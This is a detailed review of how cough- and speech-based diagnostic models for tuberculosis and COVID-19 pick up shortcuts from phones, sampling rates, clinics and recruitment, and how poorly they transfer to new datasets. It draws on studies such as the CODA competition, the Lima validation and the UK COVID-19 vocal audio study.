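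Suppose a phone weakens sounds at 3,000 Hz by 4 decibels. At that frequency, a loud frame that should measure 60 decibels comes out at 56, and a quiet one that should measure 40 comes out at 36. One person's cough may differ from another's by far more than 4 decibels. But if a hundred people cough into this phone and a hundred similar people cough into one with a flat response, the individual differences mostly average out and the 4-decibel gap remains.

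A logistic regression could use this gap. If it gave the level at 3,000 Hz a weight of −0.5 per decibel, switching from the flat phone to the other phone would add 2 to the total, enough to raise the estimated probability of disease from 0.50 to 0.88. In practice, the phones would differ at many frequencies, and the model could combine many smaller gaps.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification*, found traces of the recording device inside networks trained to recognize places, such as airports and shopping malls, from recordings made with several devices. For each recording, they calculated the average and spread of the network's values at each frequency. These statistics predicted the device as well as or better than summaries taken along the network's other dimensions. They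 also contained information about the place, so a network that ignored them completely would lose some of what it needs to recognize the place.

The equation is an approximation. *Spectrum Correction* (Kośmider, 2021) uses a version of it and calls the model naive because it leaves out effects such as distortion that depends on how loud the sound is, but reports that it works well in practice. The equation also leaves out gain control, which changes over time, and echoes that last longer than a frame. When the cough is quiet, noise can drown it out, and the microphone's contribution becomes harder to separate. But room noise passes through the microphone too, so even a silent stretch carries some of the microphone's frequency response.

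### Telling phones apart

Salvi and colleagues tested how well a neural network could identify which of their 20 phones had recorded a one-second stretch of speech. They made the task harder by adjusting the recordings to similar volumes and compressing the differences between loud and quiet sounds. They also used different speakers for training and testing, so the network could not succeed by recognising voices. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. With recordings sampled at 44.1 kHz, the network was right almost 100% of the time, and about 95% with a tenth of the training data. At 16 kHz, its accuracy peaked at 92% and fell much further when training data were scarce.

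Frequencies above 8 kHz therefore seem especially useful for identifying phones. Frost and colleagues' tuberculosis network also responded to energy in this band. That is a reason to check whether the network had learned to recognise equipment, though it doesn't show that it had.

Another experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports the equation. They measured each phone's response with a tone that swept from 20 to 20,000 Hz, then convolved clean sounds with those responses to imitate recordings from each phone. A network trained only on these imitations could still recognise the phones in real recordings, though its accuracy was 9% lower on average. The frequency response must account for much of what makes a phone recognisable. They used only one handset of each model, so the network may have learned the quirks of those 20 handsets, or even their positions in the chamber. This hardly matters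 for a medical study in which each clinic has its own phone, because recognising the handset would identify the clinic just as well.

A recognisable microphone can also change a diagnosis. In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect voice disorders from speech that a German research group had recorded with a headset microphone. They used the 20 measured responses to make the test recordings sound as if each phone had made them. On the original recordings, the networks had an unweighted average recall (here, the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 84%. The simulated phones reduced it by only about 2.6 percentage points on average, but with a simulated phone, one network changed its diagnosis for 10% of speakers and the other for 7%, although the voices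 were identical.

One network lost 12.53 points with the worst phone, a Moto G9. Ewert and colleagues think this is because the phone strongly weakens sounds between 500 and 2,000 Hz. But Salvi and colleagues, who supplied the measurements, describe the Moto G9 Power's response as almost flat. The phone's speech detector may have muted part of the sweeping tone, which would look like a missing band of frequencies. If so, the 12.53-point loss may overstate how much the network would lose on speech recorded with that phone.

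This loss comes from the unfamiliar recording equipment, not from a shortcut. A shortcut requires the equipment to differ between people with and without the disease. All the original training recordings came from the same type of microphone, so the networks could not have learned to associate a phone with a diagnosis.

### How the trace becomes linked to the disease

A trace of the recording most obviously becomes a diagnosis when patients are recorded in one setting and healthy people in another. *Comparator Loss* (2025) describes a speech collection in which people who expected to lose their voices recorded themselves remotely through a website, in whatever conditions they had, while healthy volunteers made their recordings under more controlled conditions. The paper acknowledges that models may partly learn to tell the two kinds of recording apart. The same problem would arise if patients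 were recorded in hospital and healthy people at home.

Even when everyone gives recordings in a clinic, the clinics may differ. Zhang and colleagues analysed coughs from the three CODA countries that had each used a single phone model:

| Country | Phone | People | Share with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Motorola G9 Play | 157 | 48% |
| Vietnam | Oppo A54 | 161 | 40% |
| Tanzania | Nokia 3.4 | 87 | 16% |

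Knowing which phone made a recording helps predict whether the person has tuberculosis. This link appears only when someone combines the data from different countries, so it can arise even if the researchers in each country recorded patients and non-patients in exactly the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also used a Zambian dataset that largely avoids this problem. Staff there often recorded the same person on three phones and an audio recorder at once. At one clinic, 9% or 10% of the people recorded on each device had tuberculosis, and at another 21% or 22% did. Knowing the device therefore helps very little in predicting the diagnosis, although knowing the clinic still helps.

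A change of protocol during recruitment can also link a feature of the recording to the diagnosis. The organisers of a 2021 competition to detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech discovered such a link in their data, as described in *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges* (Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2022). People had submitted their recordings online and reported their own test results. In the early months, the survey did not make clear whether "negative" meant a negative test or no test, so the organisers left out all negative recordings from that period. The early version of the study had also accepted recordings with low sampling rates, which a later version rejected. As a result, every recording sampled below 12 kHz, 30 of coughs and 37 of speech, came from someone with COVID-19.

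Leaving out unreliable labels and raising the minimum sampling rate were both reasonable decisions, but together they gave the models a shortcut. Most teams' models labelled all the low-rate recordings in the test set as positive. When Coppock and colleagues removed those recordings, the unweighted average recall of the organisers' cough model fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, while that of their speech model fell only from 72.1% to 70.9%. So this shortcut explains part of the cough result and little of the speech result, and other shortcuts may remain in both.

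### When the same person is in both sets

People usually contribute several coughs, and Frost found that models can learn who is coughing along with whatever they learn about the disease. Leakage occurs when one person's recordings are split between the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising that person, without having learned anything that applies to other patients, even those with the same phone.

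Leakage is almost certain when researchers divide the coughs at random without considering who produced them. Suppose each person coughs ten times and each cough has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one of a person's coughs is in the test set, the probability that none of the other nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Many people contribute far more than ten coughs. In one Kenyan dataset, most participants contributed between 100 and 200, and a few contributed more than 1,000.

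The remedy is to divide people, instead of coughs, between the training and test sets, as Zhang and colleagues did. This works only if the records identify each person correctly. In the Zambian data, Zhang and colleagues noticed a few recordings filed under the wrong participant number, which could have put the same person in both sets. They found the errors by comparing recordings from different devices that were supposed to be of the same coughs, then corrected the labels by hand.

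Dividing people properly stops a model from benefiting by recognising individuals, but everyone recorded at a clinic may still share its phone.

### A model that recognises only the phone

In a hypothetical study of 200 people, site A has 80 patients and 20 non-patients, and site B has 20 patients and 80 non-patients. Each site records with its own phone. A model that learns only to recognise the phones gives everyone at site A the same high score and everyone at site B the same low score.

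The ROC-AUC compares every patient with every non-patient and counts a tie as half. Of the 100 patients, 80% are at site A, and of the 100 non-patients, 80% are at site B. There are four possible pairs:

| Patient from | Non-patient from | Share of pairs | Result | Adds to ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | patient scores higher | 0.64 |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | tie | 0.08 |
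| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | tie | 0.08 |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | patient scores lower | 0 |

The ROC-AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. With a threshold between the two scores, the model also has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. But within either site, everyone has the same score, so the model can't distinguish patients from non-patients. Every pair is a tie, and the ROC-AUC is 0.50.

If the sites swapped phones and each recruited the same mix of people as before, the ROC-AUC would fall to 0.20, because the model would give the high score to people at the site with fewer patients. At a third clinic that used only site A's phone, the model would flag everyone.

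The three CODA countries are less extreme. Ranking their 405 participants by phone alone, with Madagascar first and Tanzania last, would give an ROC-AUC of about 0.63. This figure is calculated from the table of countries and doesn't show that any model works this way, though Zhang and colleagues found that one model's estimates closely followed each country's tuberculosis rate. A real model would probably combine information about the phone and the cough, and its overall score would not show how much each contributed.

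The usual held-out test would not expose the problem in the two-site study. Suppose the researchers set aside 40 of the 200 people at random and train the model on the other 160. On average, the 40 include 16 patients and 4 non-patients from site A, and 4 patients and 16 non-patients from site B. The phones predict the diagnosis as well in this group as in the training group, so the expected ROC-AUC is again 0.80. Repeating the split with different people would not help, and neither would preventing leakage. The COVID-19 competition kept each participant in only one set, but its test set still contained the sampling-rate shortcut. Recruiting 2,000 people in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the same 0.80.

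## Do cough models for tuberculosis work on people recorded elsewhere?

Few researchers have tested a tuberculosis cough model on people from an independent study, as Pavel and Ciocoiu (2025) note in *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers*. One of their own tests shows how easily such tests can go wrong. It took all its coughs from tuberculosis patients from a Kenyan dataset and all its coughs from healthy people from a separate Cambridge dataset, so a model could score well or badly because of the recording conditions alone.

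Two other studies did better. One tried eleven existing models in Peru, and the other moved models between three datasets.

### Scores on familiar phones

The eleven models came from a competition based on CODA, the seven-country collection of coughs. *A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinics enrolled 2,143 adults with a new or worsening cough and recorded them on Android phones. About a quarter of them had tuberculosis. *Accelerating cough based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis* (Jaganath, Sieberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams had four months to train models on part of the data. The organisers then tested the models on people whose recordings the teams had not seen.

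Some researchers have reported far higher scores on CODA than the competitors did. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, cite one study with an ROC-AUC of 0.91 and another with an F1 score of 0.97. They note that neither study mentions keeping each person's coughs together when dividing the data, so leakage may have inflated both results. Kafentzis and Selisios did keep them together and, using 9,772 coughs from 1,105 people, got 0.68 with logistic regression and 0.70 with CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

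Adding clinical information, such as age, weight, heart rate and symptoms, raised the ROC-AUC to 0.80 or 0.81. But without a reported score for the clinical information alone, we can't tell how much the coughs contributed to the combined score.

The researchers also used a method called conformal prediction to measure how often coughs gave a clear result. It lets a model output "tuberculosis", "not tuberculosis" or "could be either", and sets the cut-offs so that the output includes the truth for about 90% of people. With coughs alone, the models gave a definite result for only 56% or 57% of people, and those results were right 74% to 78% of the time.

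All these figures describe people from the same countries as the training data, whom staff recorded on the same kinds of phones.

### Eleven models in Lima

Zimmer (2025), in *Making cough count*, tested the competition's models on 303 coughing adults from health facilities in Lima, 97 of whom had tuberculosis. Staff used the same recording app as in CODA and similar laboratory tests, but different phones. Zimmer's team ran the competitors' software as submitted, without adjusting it for Peru, much as a clinic would. These are the ROC-AUCs for six of the eleven:

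| Team | CODA | Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Team | 0.743 | 0.615 |
| AI-Campus High School Team | 0.731 | 0.541 |
| Raghava India TB | 0.730 | 0.601 |
| Yuanfang Guan Lab Team | 0.727 | 0.530 |
| LCL | 0.689 | 0.604 |
| yhwei | 0.645 | 0.480 |

Across all eleven, the average fell from 0.70 to 0.56. Only four models had a 95% confidence interval that lay wholly above 0.5. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of patients, the Blue Team's model cleared 24% of the people without tuberculosis in Lima. It had cleared 35% in CODA, and the World Health Organization asks for 70%. (The journal version, *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026), gives the original range as 0.689 to 0.743, which leaves out the weakest model.)

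Zimmer expected some decline because nobody in the training data came from Peru. The journal version also stresses population differences that affect how people cough and how common tuberculosis is. In the thesis, the models' median ROC-AUC was 0.70 for people who had had tuberculosis before and 0.55 for everyone else. Past tuberculosis can leave lasting lung damage, which might change a cough. But only 8 of the 42 people with a history of tuberculosis had it at the time, so the 0.70 is very uncertain.

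Zimmer also mentions the different phones. The study can't separate the two explanations because the people and the phones changed together.

A third possibility is that a model improved its score in CODA by recognising phones from countries with a lot of tuberculosis, as in the two-site example. This would not help in Lima, where everyone came from one city, so scores would fall even if the coughs there sounded exactly like those in the training data.

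The Yuanfang Guan Lab team's model used the total number of coughs recorded from each person, which depends on how staff made the recordings as well as on the illness. The model's ROC-AUC fell by 0.197, more than any other model's. This is only one model, and the cough count may not have caused the drop.

### From one dataset to another

Zhang and colleagues trained models on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The first was the part of CODA covering the 405 people in Madagascar, Vietnam and Tanzania. The second was the Zambian dataset, from two clinics in Lusaka where people coughed on request.

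The third, TBscreen, comes from Nairobi. Its designers tried to avoid the usual differences between tuberculosis patients and the comparison group. Both groups coughed in the same controlled setting and had similar demographics, and the comparison group had other respiratory illnesses. A Pixel phone and two microphones recorded the coughs simultaneously. TBscreen includes both spontaneous ("passive") coughs and coughs produced on request ("forced").

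Zhang and colleagues built classical and deep models. The classical models applied methods such as logistic regression to measured features of the sound or to embeddings from CLAP, a network other researchers had trained to match sounds with written descriptions. The deep models were neural networks that took spectrograms as input. VGGish, a network designed for general audio classification, worked best.

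Zhang and colleagues used nested cross-validation to get the internal scores. They divided the people in each dataset into five groups and tested on each group in turn, using a model trained on the other four. They chose the detailed settings by splitting the training groups again, so the test group had no influence on those settings. However, they used the test groups to choose broader features of the design, such as the type of network, so they describe the internal scores as upper bounds. The external scores do not have this problem.

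These are the results for the network trained on the Zambian phones:

| Tested on | What changed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Other people in the Zambian phone recordings | only the people | 0.76 |
| The Zambian audio recorder | people and device | 0.72 |
| TBscreen, forced coughs | country, devices and protocol | 0.74 |
| TBscreen, passive coughs | the same, and the type of cough | 0.63 |
| CODA | countries, devices and protocol | 0.58 |

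The networks trained on the other datasets transferred worse. One trained on TBscreen's passive coughs scored 0.73 on its own dataset and one trained on CODA scored 0.64, but both fell below 0.6 on other datasets. The classical models scored between 0.63 and 0.71 on their own datasets and consistently lower on others. Their scores depended far more on the training and test data than on the features or classifier, so a better algorithm would probably not have made them transfer well.

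The internal Zambian score of 0.76 is more reassuring than most because the network did about equally well within each clinic. Recognising the clinic could have raised the overall score, but it would not help distinguish between patients at the same clinic.

The score of 0.74 on forced coughs looks like a success, because the network was trained on forced coughs recorded on phones in Zambia and seemed to work almost as well on them in Kenya. It scored lower on passive coughs, which is consistent with what TBscreen's designers found when models trained on passive coughs did poorly on forced ones.

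The forced-cough recordings include only about five or six people without tuberculosis on each device. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.80, which seems much too narrow. For 33 patients and 5 other people, a standard formula gives roughly 0.54 to 0.94, so the true score could be close to chance or excellent. Their cross-validation produced ten versions of the network, all tested on the same people. If they treated these as ten independent tests, the interval would shrink by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), which is almost exactly the difference in width between the two intervals.

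The same correction would widen the interval for CODA from 0.56–0.60 to about 0.52–0.64. The network probably detected something in the CODA recordings, but not enough to be useful.

### Are the equipment or the people to blame?

Based on four pieces of evidence, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main reason the models failed to transfer is probably that researchers made the recordings in different ways.

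They first compared groups of recordings using a statistical measure of distance. CLAP embeddings from different datasets barely overlapped. Even within one dataset, recordings from different devices or places were often far apart, while recordings of people with and without tuberculosis were often close together. Measured features of the sound showed a similar pattern.

This means that the place and equipment affected the recordings much more than tuberculosis did, but it doesn't show that a classifier used those effects. CLAP wasn't trained to find tuberculosis, and a classifier can pick out a small consistent difference among many larger irrelevant ones. The groups in CODA also differ in both phone and country, so some of the distance between them may come from differences between the people.

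In the second test, Zhang and colleagues closely reproduced the competition's best entry but trained it only on coughs produced on request. They then compared the average predicted probability of tuberculosis in each country with the share of participants there who had it, separately for people with and without the disease. If the network responded only to tuberculosis, people without it should have received about the same average in every country, giving a slope of zero. The slope was 1.20 for people without tuberculosis and 1.30 for people with it.

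The tuberculosis rate was 48% in Madagascar and 16% in Tanzania. A slope of 1.20 implies that people without the disease received an average predicted probability about 38 percentage points higher in Madagascar than in Tanzania. If every country used the same threshold, a model like this would flag nearly everyone in some places and almost nobody in others.

The tuberculosis rate explained 95% of the variation between countries among people without the disease (an R² of 0.95) and 89% among those with it. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many countries this analysis included, but they trained their other CODA models on data from three. Two unrelated quantities would produce an R² of at least 0.95 about one time in seven with three countries, but less than one time in a thousand with all seven.

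The slope is more informative than the R² if there were only three countries, because it measures the size of the difference. It doesn't prove that the network recognised phones. People without tuberculosis in a high-prevalence country may be more likely to have lung damage from an earlier infection, which could make their coughs sound more like patients' coughs.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a more conservative design, which reduced the slope to 0.33 for both groups. That would cut the 38-point gap between Madagascar and Tanzania to about 11 points. The new design used a different network, removed the sound before and after the cough, balanced the training data by country as well as diagnosis, and discarded frequencies above 8,000 Hz. The winning entry had used frequencies up to 15,000 Hz, including the band that helped Salvi and colleagues identify phones.

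Any of these changes could have reduced the slope, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend the comparison to separate their effects. The new network's predictions were also less extreme overall, which would flatten the line even if the network relied on country just as much. The R² values were still 0.75 and 0.84.

A doctor who works where tuberculosis is common is right to suspect it more often, and a model can reasonably use the local rate too. But a doctor knows where the clinic is, while a model that infers the rate from the phone that made the recording will get it wrong if someone uses that phone in a country where tuberculosis is more or less common.

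### What a change of phone costs

Many of the same people in the Zambian data were recorded on several devices, so a model can't use the device as a shortcut. This allows a cleaner test of how the equipment affects results. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on recordings from each of four devices, then tested each network on recordings of new people from all four. Scores were generally lower when the test device differed from the training device.

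Networks trained on recordings from a Galaxy A22 phone did best and transferred best to other devices. This was unexpected because the audio recorder should have a flatter frequency response. Recordings that resemble those from other phones may be more useful for training than recordings that reproduce the sound most faithfully.

Next, they trained on three devices and tested on the fourth. These are the ROC-AUCs when the recorder was the unfamiliar device:

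| Training device | ROC-AUC on the recorder |
|---|---|
| Pixel 3a | 0.675 |
| Galaxy A12 | 0.655 |
| Galaxy A22 | 0.725 |
| All three phones | 0.732 |

Zhang and colleagues say that training on several devices improves performance on new ones. The improvement was 0.047 over the average single phone but only 0.007 over the best one, the Galaxy A22, a negligible difference in a test with about 34 tuberculosis patients. Training on several phones is still useful because it protects against choosing a bad one, and a research team usually won't know in advance which phone is best.

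The benefit did not come from having more data. The three phones covered nearly the same people, and the result held when Zhang and colleagues reduced the combined training data to the size of a single phone's. (The text counts 628 to 642 people per phone, but a table in the same paper gives only about half as many.)

Most of the loss on CODA probably came from something other than an unfamiliar microphone, such as the patients, the cough protocol, the room or how researchers decided who had tuberculosis. In the main comparison, the network's score fell by 0.04 from the Zambian phones to the recorder, but by 0.18 from the phones to CODA. The recorder is only one device, though, and a phone with aggressive noise suppression might lower the score more.

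### The comparison with clinical information

The fourth piece of evidence came from a model that used no sound. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on nine facts about each person: age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous tuberculosis, how long the cough had lasted, fever, weight loss and night sweats. When trained on the Zambian data, it scored 0.75 internally, 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA. Across all combinations of datasets, its external scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.71.

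Zhang and colleagues reason that differences between populations should hurt this model too. Since it transferred more steadily than the cough models, they attribute much of the cough models' extra drop in performance to the recordings.

This is reasonable, but a change in population can affect some kinds of information more than others. Suppose one clinic sees many people with asthma and another sees many with chronic bronchitis. The two groups might give similar answers about fever and weight loss but have very different coughs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anatomy, other lung diseases and cultural habits of coughing could affect the sound. The two tests on CODA also involved different groups, with 1,037 people for the clinical model and 405 for the cough models.

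The clinical model was not especially stable either. Its performance fell by about 0.10 when it was tested on data from outside Zambia, and some of the associations it had learned did not hold elsewhere. Smoking raised predicted risk in the model trained on Zambian data but lowered it in the models trained on the other two datasets. Previous tuberculosis raised predicted risk in two models and lowered it in the one trained on CODA. Weight loss was more consistent, raising predicted risk in all three.

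Zhang and colleagues also tried established methods for domain generalisation, which aim to teach a model patterns that hold across several sources of data. None consistently improved the external scores. These methods need several large, well-balanced sources, which tuberculosis researchers do not have. If most people recorded on one phone have tuberculosis and most people recorded on another do not, training a model to ignore differences between the phones may also make it ignore some signs of the disease.

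Starting from OPERA, a network trained on respiratory sounds, did not help either. It did no better than networks trained on general audio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collections used to train respiratory networks are small and come from a few studies, each with its own devices and protocol. The networks may therefore have learned features of the recording equipment as well as of the respiratory sounds.

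### A better result from the same hospitals

Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Tuberculosis Screening in a High-burden Setting using Cough Analysis*, report much higher scores. They analysed coughs from 500 people in Lusaka: 201 with tuberculosis, 150 with other respiratory diseases and 149 healthy. They took large networks that others had trained on speech and trained them further on coughs. The best had an ROC-AUC of 0.852 for separating tuberculosis patients from everyone else, 0.904 from healthy people and 0.801 from people with other respiratory diseases. The last figure is the most relevant to triage, where most people have a cough.

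Ma and colleagues recorded people in Kanyama and Chawama, the same two sites that Zhang and colleagues used, and the same Zambian research institute took part in both projects. But the two datasets appear to be separate. Ma and colleagues used a pair of RØDE microphones and two Samsung phones in foam-lined sheds, while the other project used an audio recorder and three phones. Ma and colleagues also recruited patients and comparison groups separately, so 40% of their participants had tuberculosis, a much larger share than in the other dataset. Researchers published a benchmark using that other dataset in March 2024, five months before Ma and colleagues finished recruiting. Neither paper rules out that some people took part in both projects.

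Ma and colleagues tested their networks by cross-validation within the 500 people, with no external validation, and they list the single region as a limitation. Based on several checks, they describe the model as robust to background noise, recording time and different devices.

To test the effect of background noise, they trained a network on parts of the recordings that contained no cough. Its ROC-AUC was 0.699, compared with 0.562 for a network trained and tested on artificial white noise, so the background alone contained information about the diagnosis. They then tested the network trained on coughs on background alone. It scored 0.586, which was close to chance, so they concluded that this network relied little on background noise.

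That test is some evidence that the network doesn't simply rely on background, but it could still be using cues from the recording. A network trained on coughs hasn't learned to handle recordings without them, so it might fail on background alone yet still use the noise around a cough, especially since Ma and colleagues kept 200 milliseconds before and after each cough. It might also use the microphone's effect on the cough itself, which would be hard to detect in a quiet background.

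The check on recording time showed no significant difference between the groups in the hour of day, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that staff recorded 48% of the tuberculosis patients on days when they recorded only tuberculosis patients. Anything that changed from day to day could therefore help to predict the diagnosis. This might include nearby noise and the effect of the microphone's cover, a piece of disposable gown that staff replaced every day.

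The networks scored 0.835 on phone recordings and 0.852 on recordings from the microphones. The phone score is only slightly lower, but the training data included recordings from both, so the result doesn't show how well the networks would work on an unfamiliar phone.

Ma and colleagues avoided a more serious problem that they identify in an earlier study of Swaasa, a cough-analysis product. Researchers in that study had recorded the people with symptoms but no tuberculosis a year earlier, at another hospital and with different equipment. In Lusaka, every group was recorded with the same equipment at the same sites. But the patients came from tuberculosis clinics, people with other illnesses came from outpatient departments, and the healthy group included caregivers and health workers. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review, warns that people chosen separately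 this way may not resemble the people who would come for screening.

The researchers claim that the model meets the World Health Organization's standard when it uses age, sex, body mass index and symptoms as well as the cough. They report 90.3% sensitivity and 73.1% specificity for distinguishing tuberculosis patients from everyone else.

The reported sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 73.1% appear to be swapped. With 201 patients and 299 other people, a model with those figures would raise about 182 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so about 69% of its alarms would be correct. Ma and colleagues report 83.3%, which fits a model that caught 73.1% of the patients and cleared 90.3% of the others. A swap would also explain why the reported sensitivity falls to 80.6%, while the reported specificity stays the same, when the comparison group is people with other respiratory diseases. Sensitivity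 depends only on the patients, who were the same in every comparison, so the specificity should have changed instead.

If the figures are reversed, the model missed more than a quarter of the patients at that threshold. At another threshold, it would have correctly identified 83.1% of patients and correctly ruled out tuberculosis in 85.6% of everyone else, so with a further adjustment to the threshold, it might still meet the standard when half of the comparison group is healthy. The mistake would not affect the ROC-AUCs. Like Kafentzis and Selisios, Ma and colleagues do not report a model that used clinical information alone.

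The TBscreen classifier did better when the disease was more severe, with an ROC-AUC of 0.87 for patients with more bacteria and 0.89 for those with cavities in their lungs. Traces of the phone or room should not vary with severity unless staff recorded the sickest patients differently, which the controlled setting makes less likely. So the classifier may well have detected real signs of disease in Nairobi. But when Zhang and colleagues trained their own network on TBscreen's passive coughs, its ROC-AUC fell below 0.6 on both CODA and the Zambian data.

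## Have similar shortcuts been found in COVID-19, speech, heart and lung recordings?

Most of the tuberculosis studies had no more than a few thousand participants, too few to compare many patients with people who were similar in every other measured way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a British team recorded almost 68,000 people, enough to make that comparison.

### COVID-19 before and after matching

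Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that a computer could detect COVID-19 from a cough, a breath or a few words. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) counted 93 such papers published by July 2022. Of these, 75 reported an ROC-AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 above 0.90. Some of the data were weak. One highly cited dataset, with a reported accuracy of 99%, did not require participants to have taken a COVID-19 test. Another, with a reported F1 score of 0.93, contained 91 people, only 14 of whom had the disease.

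Coppock and colleagues collected better data as part of the UK government's response to the pandemic. Between March 2021 and March 2022, adults who had recently taken a PCR test for the virus could volunteer to record themselves through a website. They read out a sentence, made three sharp "ha" sounds, coughed once, and then coughed three times. The researchers linked the recordings to each person's official test result. After exclusions, there were 67,842 participants, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

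They fixed their analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of model. The results below are for a transformer, a type of neural network, which had already learned from more than two million recordings of speech and everyday sounds. In one test, they divided the participants at random into a training set and a test set. In another, they used matched participants, 907 with COVID-19 and 907 without. For every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and six questions about symptoms and asthma, the two groups contained the same number of people. These are the ROC-AUCs:

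| Recording | Random test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.561 |
| "Ha" sounds | 0.750 | 0.581 |

For the sentence, the confidence intervals are 0.838 to 0.854 and 0.594 to 0.644. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the network in the first was trained on more than twice as many people. But the network in the second scored 0.800 on unmatched people when it analysed the sentence, so matching accounts for most of the fall. Training on matched people raised the score only from 0.619 to 0.635.

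The likely cause of the high first score is the way people joined the study. Some came through NHS Test and Trace, the public testing service, which mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms. Others came through REACT, a survey of how common the virus was. It tested a random sample of people registered with the health service, whether or not they felt ill, and it brought in a higher proportion of people who tested negative. Together, the two routes produced this mix:

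| | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

Among the participants, 96% of those with COVID-19 had symptoms, compared with 27% of those without it. Asking people whether they had any symptoms would therefore give an ROC-AUC of 0.85, about the same as the 0.846 the network scored from the recorded sentence.

Symptoms are less closely linked to infection in the general population, where many infected people feel fine and many uninfected people have colds. Coppock and colleagues assumed that 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. Under that assumption, asking people whether they have symptoms would score 0.73. The network scored 0.733 on a test set they built with those proportions.

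A network that detected little more than signs of a cold would produce both of these near-matches, though they could also be coincidences. The network's embeddings provide more direct evidence. Among unmatched people, the embeddings grouped by COVID-19 result, but the same groups also corresponded to whether the person had a cough. Among matched people, they still grouped by cough but no longer by COVID-19 result.

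This shortcut is unusual because COVID-19 does cause coughs and sore throats, but the strength of the link between the symptoms and the disease depended on how people came to take part. Participants had reported the symptoms themselves, and a listener could probably hear many of them, so the cue was not really imperceptible.

Matching people on symptoms removes some of the real effects of the disease. Coppock and colleagues defend this by arguing that a questionnaire can measure those effects more easily than a microphone can. The matched score shows how well the sound distinguishes people who gave the same questionnaire answers.

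They also compared symptoms with sound directly in the simulated general population. A model that used reported symptoms and facts such as age and gender had an ROC-AUC of 0.757 (0.743 to 0.771), compared with 0.733 (0.717 to 0.748) for a model that used sound. A model that combined both had 0.787 (0.772 to 0.801). On a set of recordings collected by other researchers, a symptom model scored 0.81, and the best sound model scored 0.68 from coughs.

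The study's title says there is no evidence of an improvement over symptom checkers, which is true of sound alone. But adding sound to the questionnaire improved the ROC-AUC by 0.03, a small gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether it would help in practice depended on how common the virus was and how the researchers weighed missed infections against unnecessary isolation. It also isn't clear that the extra information came from the disease.

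### What remained after matching

Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to find out whether the remaining score of about 0.62 came from COVID-19 or from something they had not measured, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. They describe both as exploratory.

One method replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. This should remove any sound that only COVID-19 causes, so a model relying on such sounds alone should score an ROC-AUC of 0.50, which is chance. A simpler model that had scored 0.60 on the real recordings scored 0.55 on the substitutes. This suggests that about half of its advantage over chance came from properties that uninfected people's recordings also had.

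The other method used a deliberately weak model, which the researchers thought was too simple to detect a real sign of COVID-19. They removed the people it classified correctly, and the transformer's average of sensitivity and specificity on everyone else fell to 0.51, almost exactly chance. This result is harder to interpret because if two models use the same cue, removing the people one classified correctly will lower the other's score, even when the cue is a real sign of disease. Coppock and colleagues compared this with removing people at random, but their argument still depends on the weak model being unable to detect a real sign of COVID-19.

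The sampling rate is one possible shortcut, but its effect has not been measured. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (2022) reports that the three-cough recordings had sampling rates from 8,000 to 192,000 Hz. Converting them to 16,000 Hz for the transformer would not have hidden this difference. Coppock and colleagues standardised the recording procedure across phones and computers to reduce this kind of problem, but they did not match people on sampling rate or device. The sampling rate could have helped the network only if it differed between infected and uninfected people of the same age and with the same symptoms.

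The clearest demonstration of a shortcut in COVID-19 recordings comes from the 2021 competition, where only infected people's recordings had sampling rates below 12 kHz. Those recordings lacked frequencies above 6 kHz. People can hear well above that, so the cue was probably audible, and a listener comparing the files might have noticed that some sounded duller. Nobody did, and the organisers wrote that they regretted not finding it earlier.

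The competition's models may have relied on other shared cues too. In summarizing the results, Coppock and colleagues report that the teams' models tended to detect and miss the same infected people. Combining the best entries by majority vote improved the result by only 0.3 percentage points for coughs and 0.8 for speech. The entries were no better at detecting infected people with symptoms than those without, so there is no sign that they relied mainly on symptoms, as the UK network seems to have done.

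The models did not transfer well to other datasets. *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet (CIdeR)* (2021) describes a network trained on the competition's coughs. It scored 0.732 on that dataset but 0.512 and 0.552 on two others (0.5 is chance). The sampling rate is unlikely to explain all of this drop, because the organisers' cough model still did much better than chance after they removed the low-rate recordings.

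### Diagnosing people from the gaps in their speech

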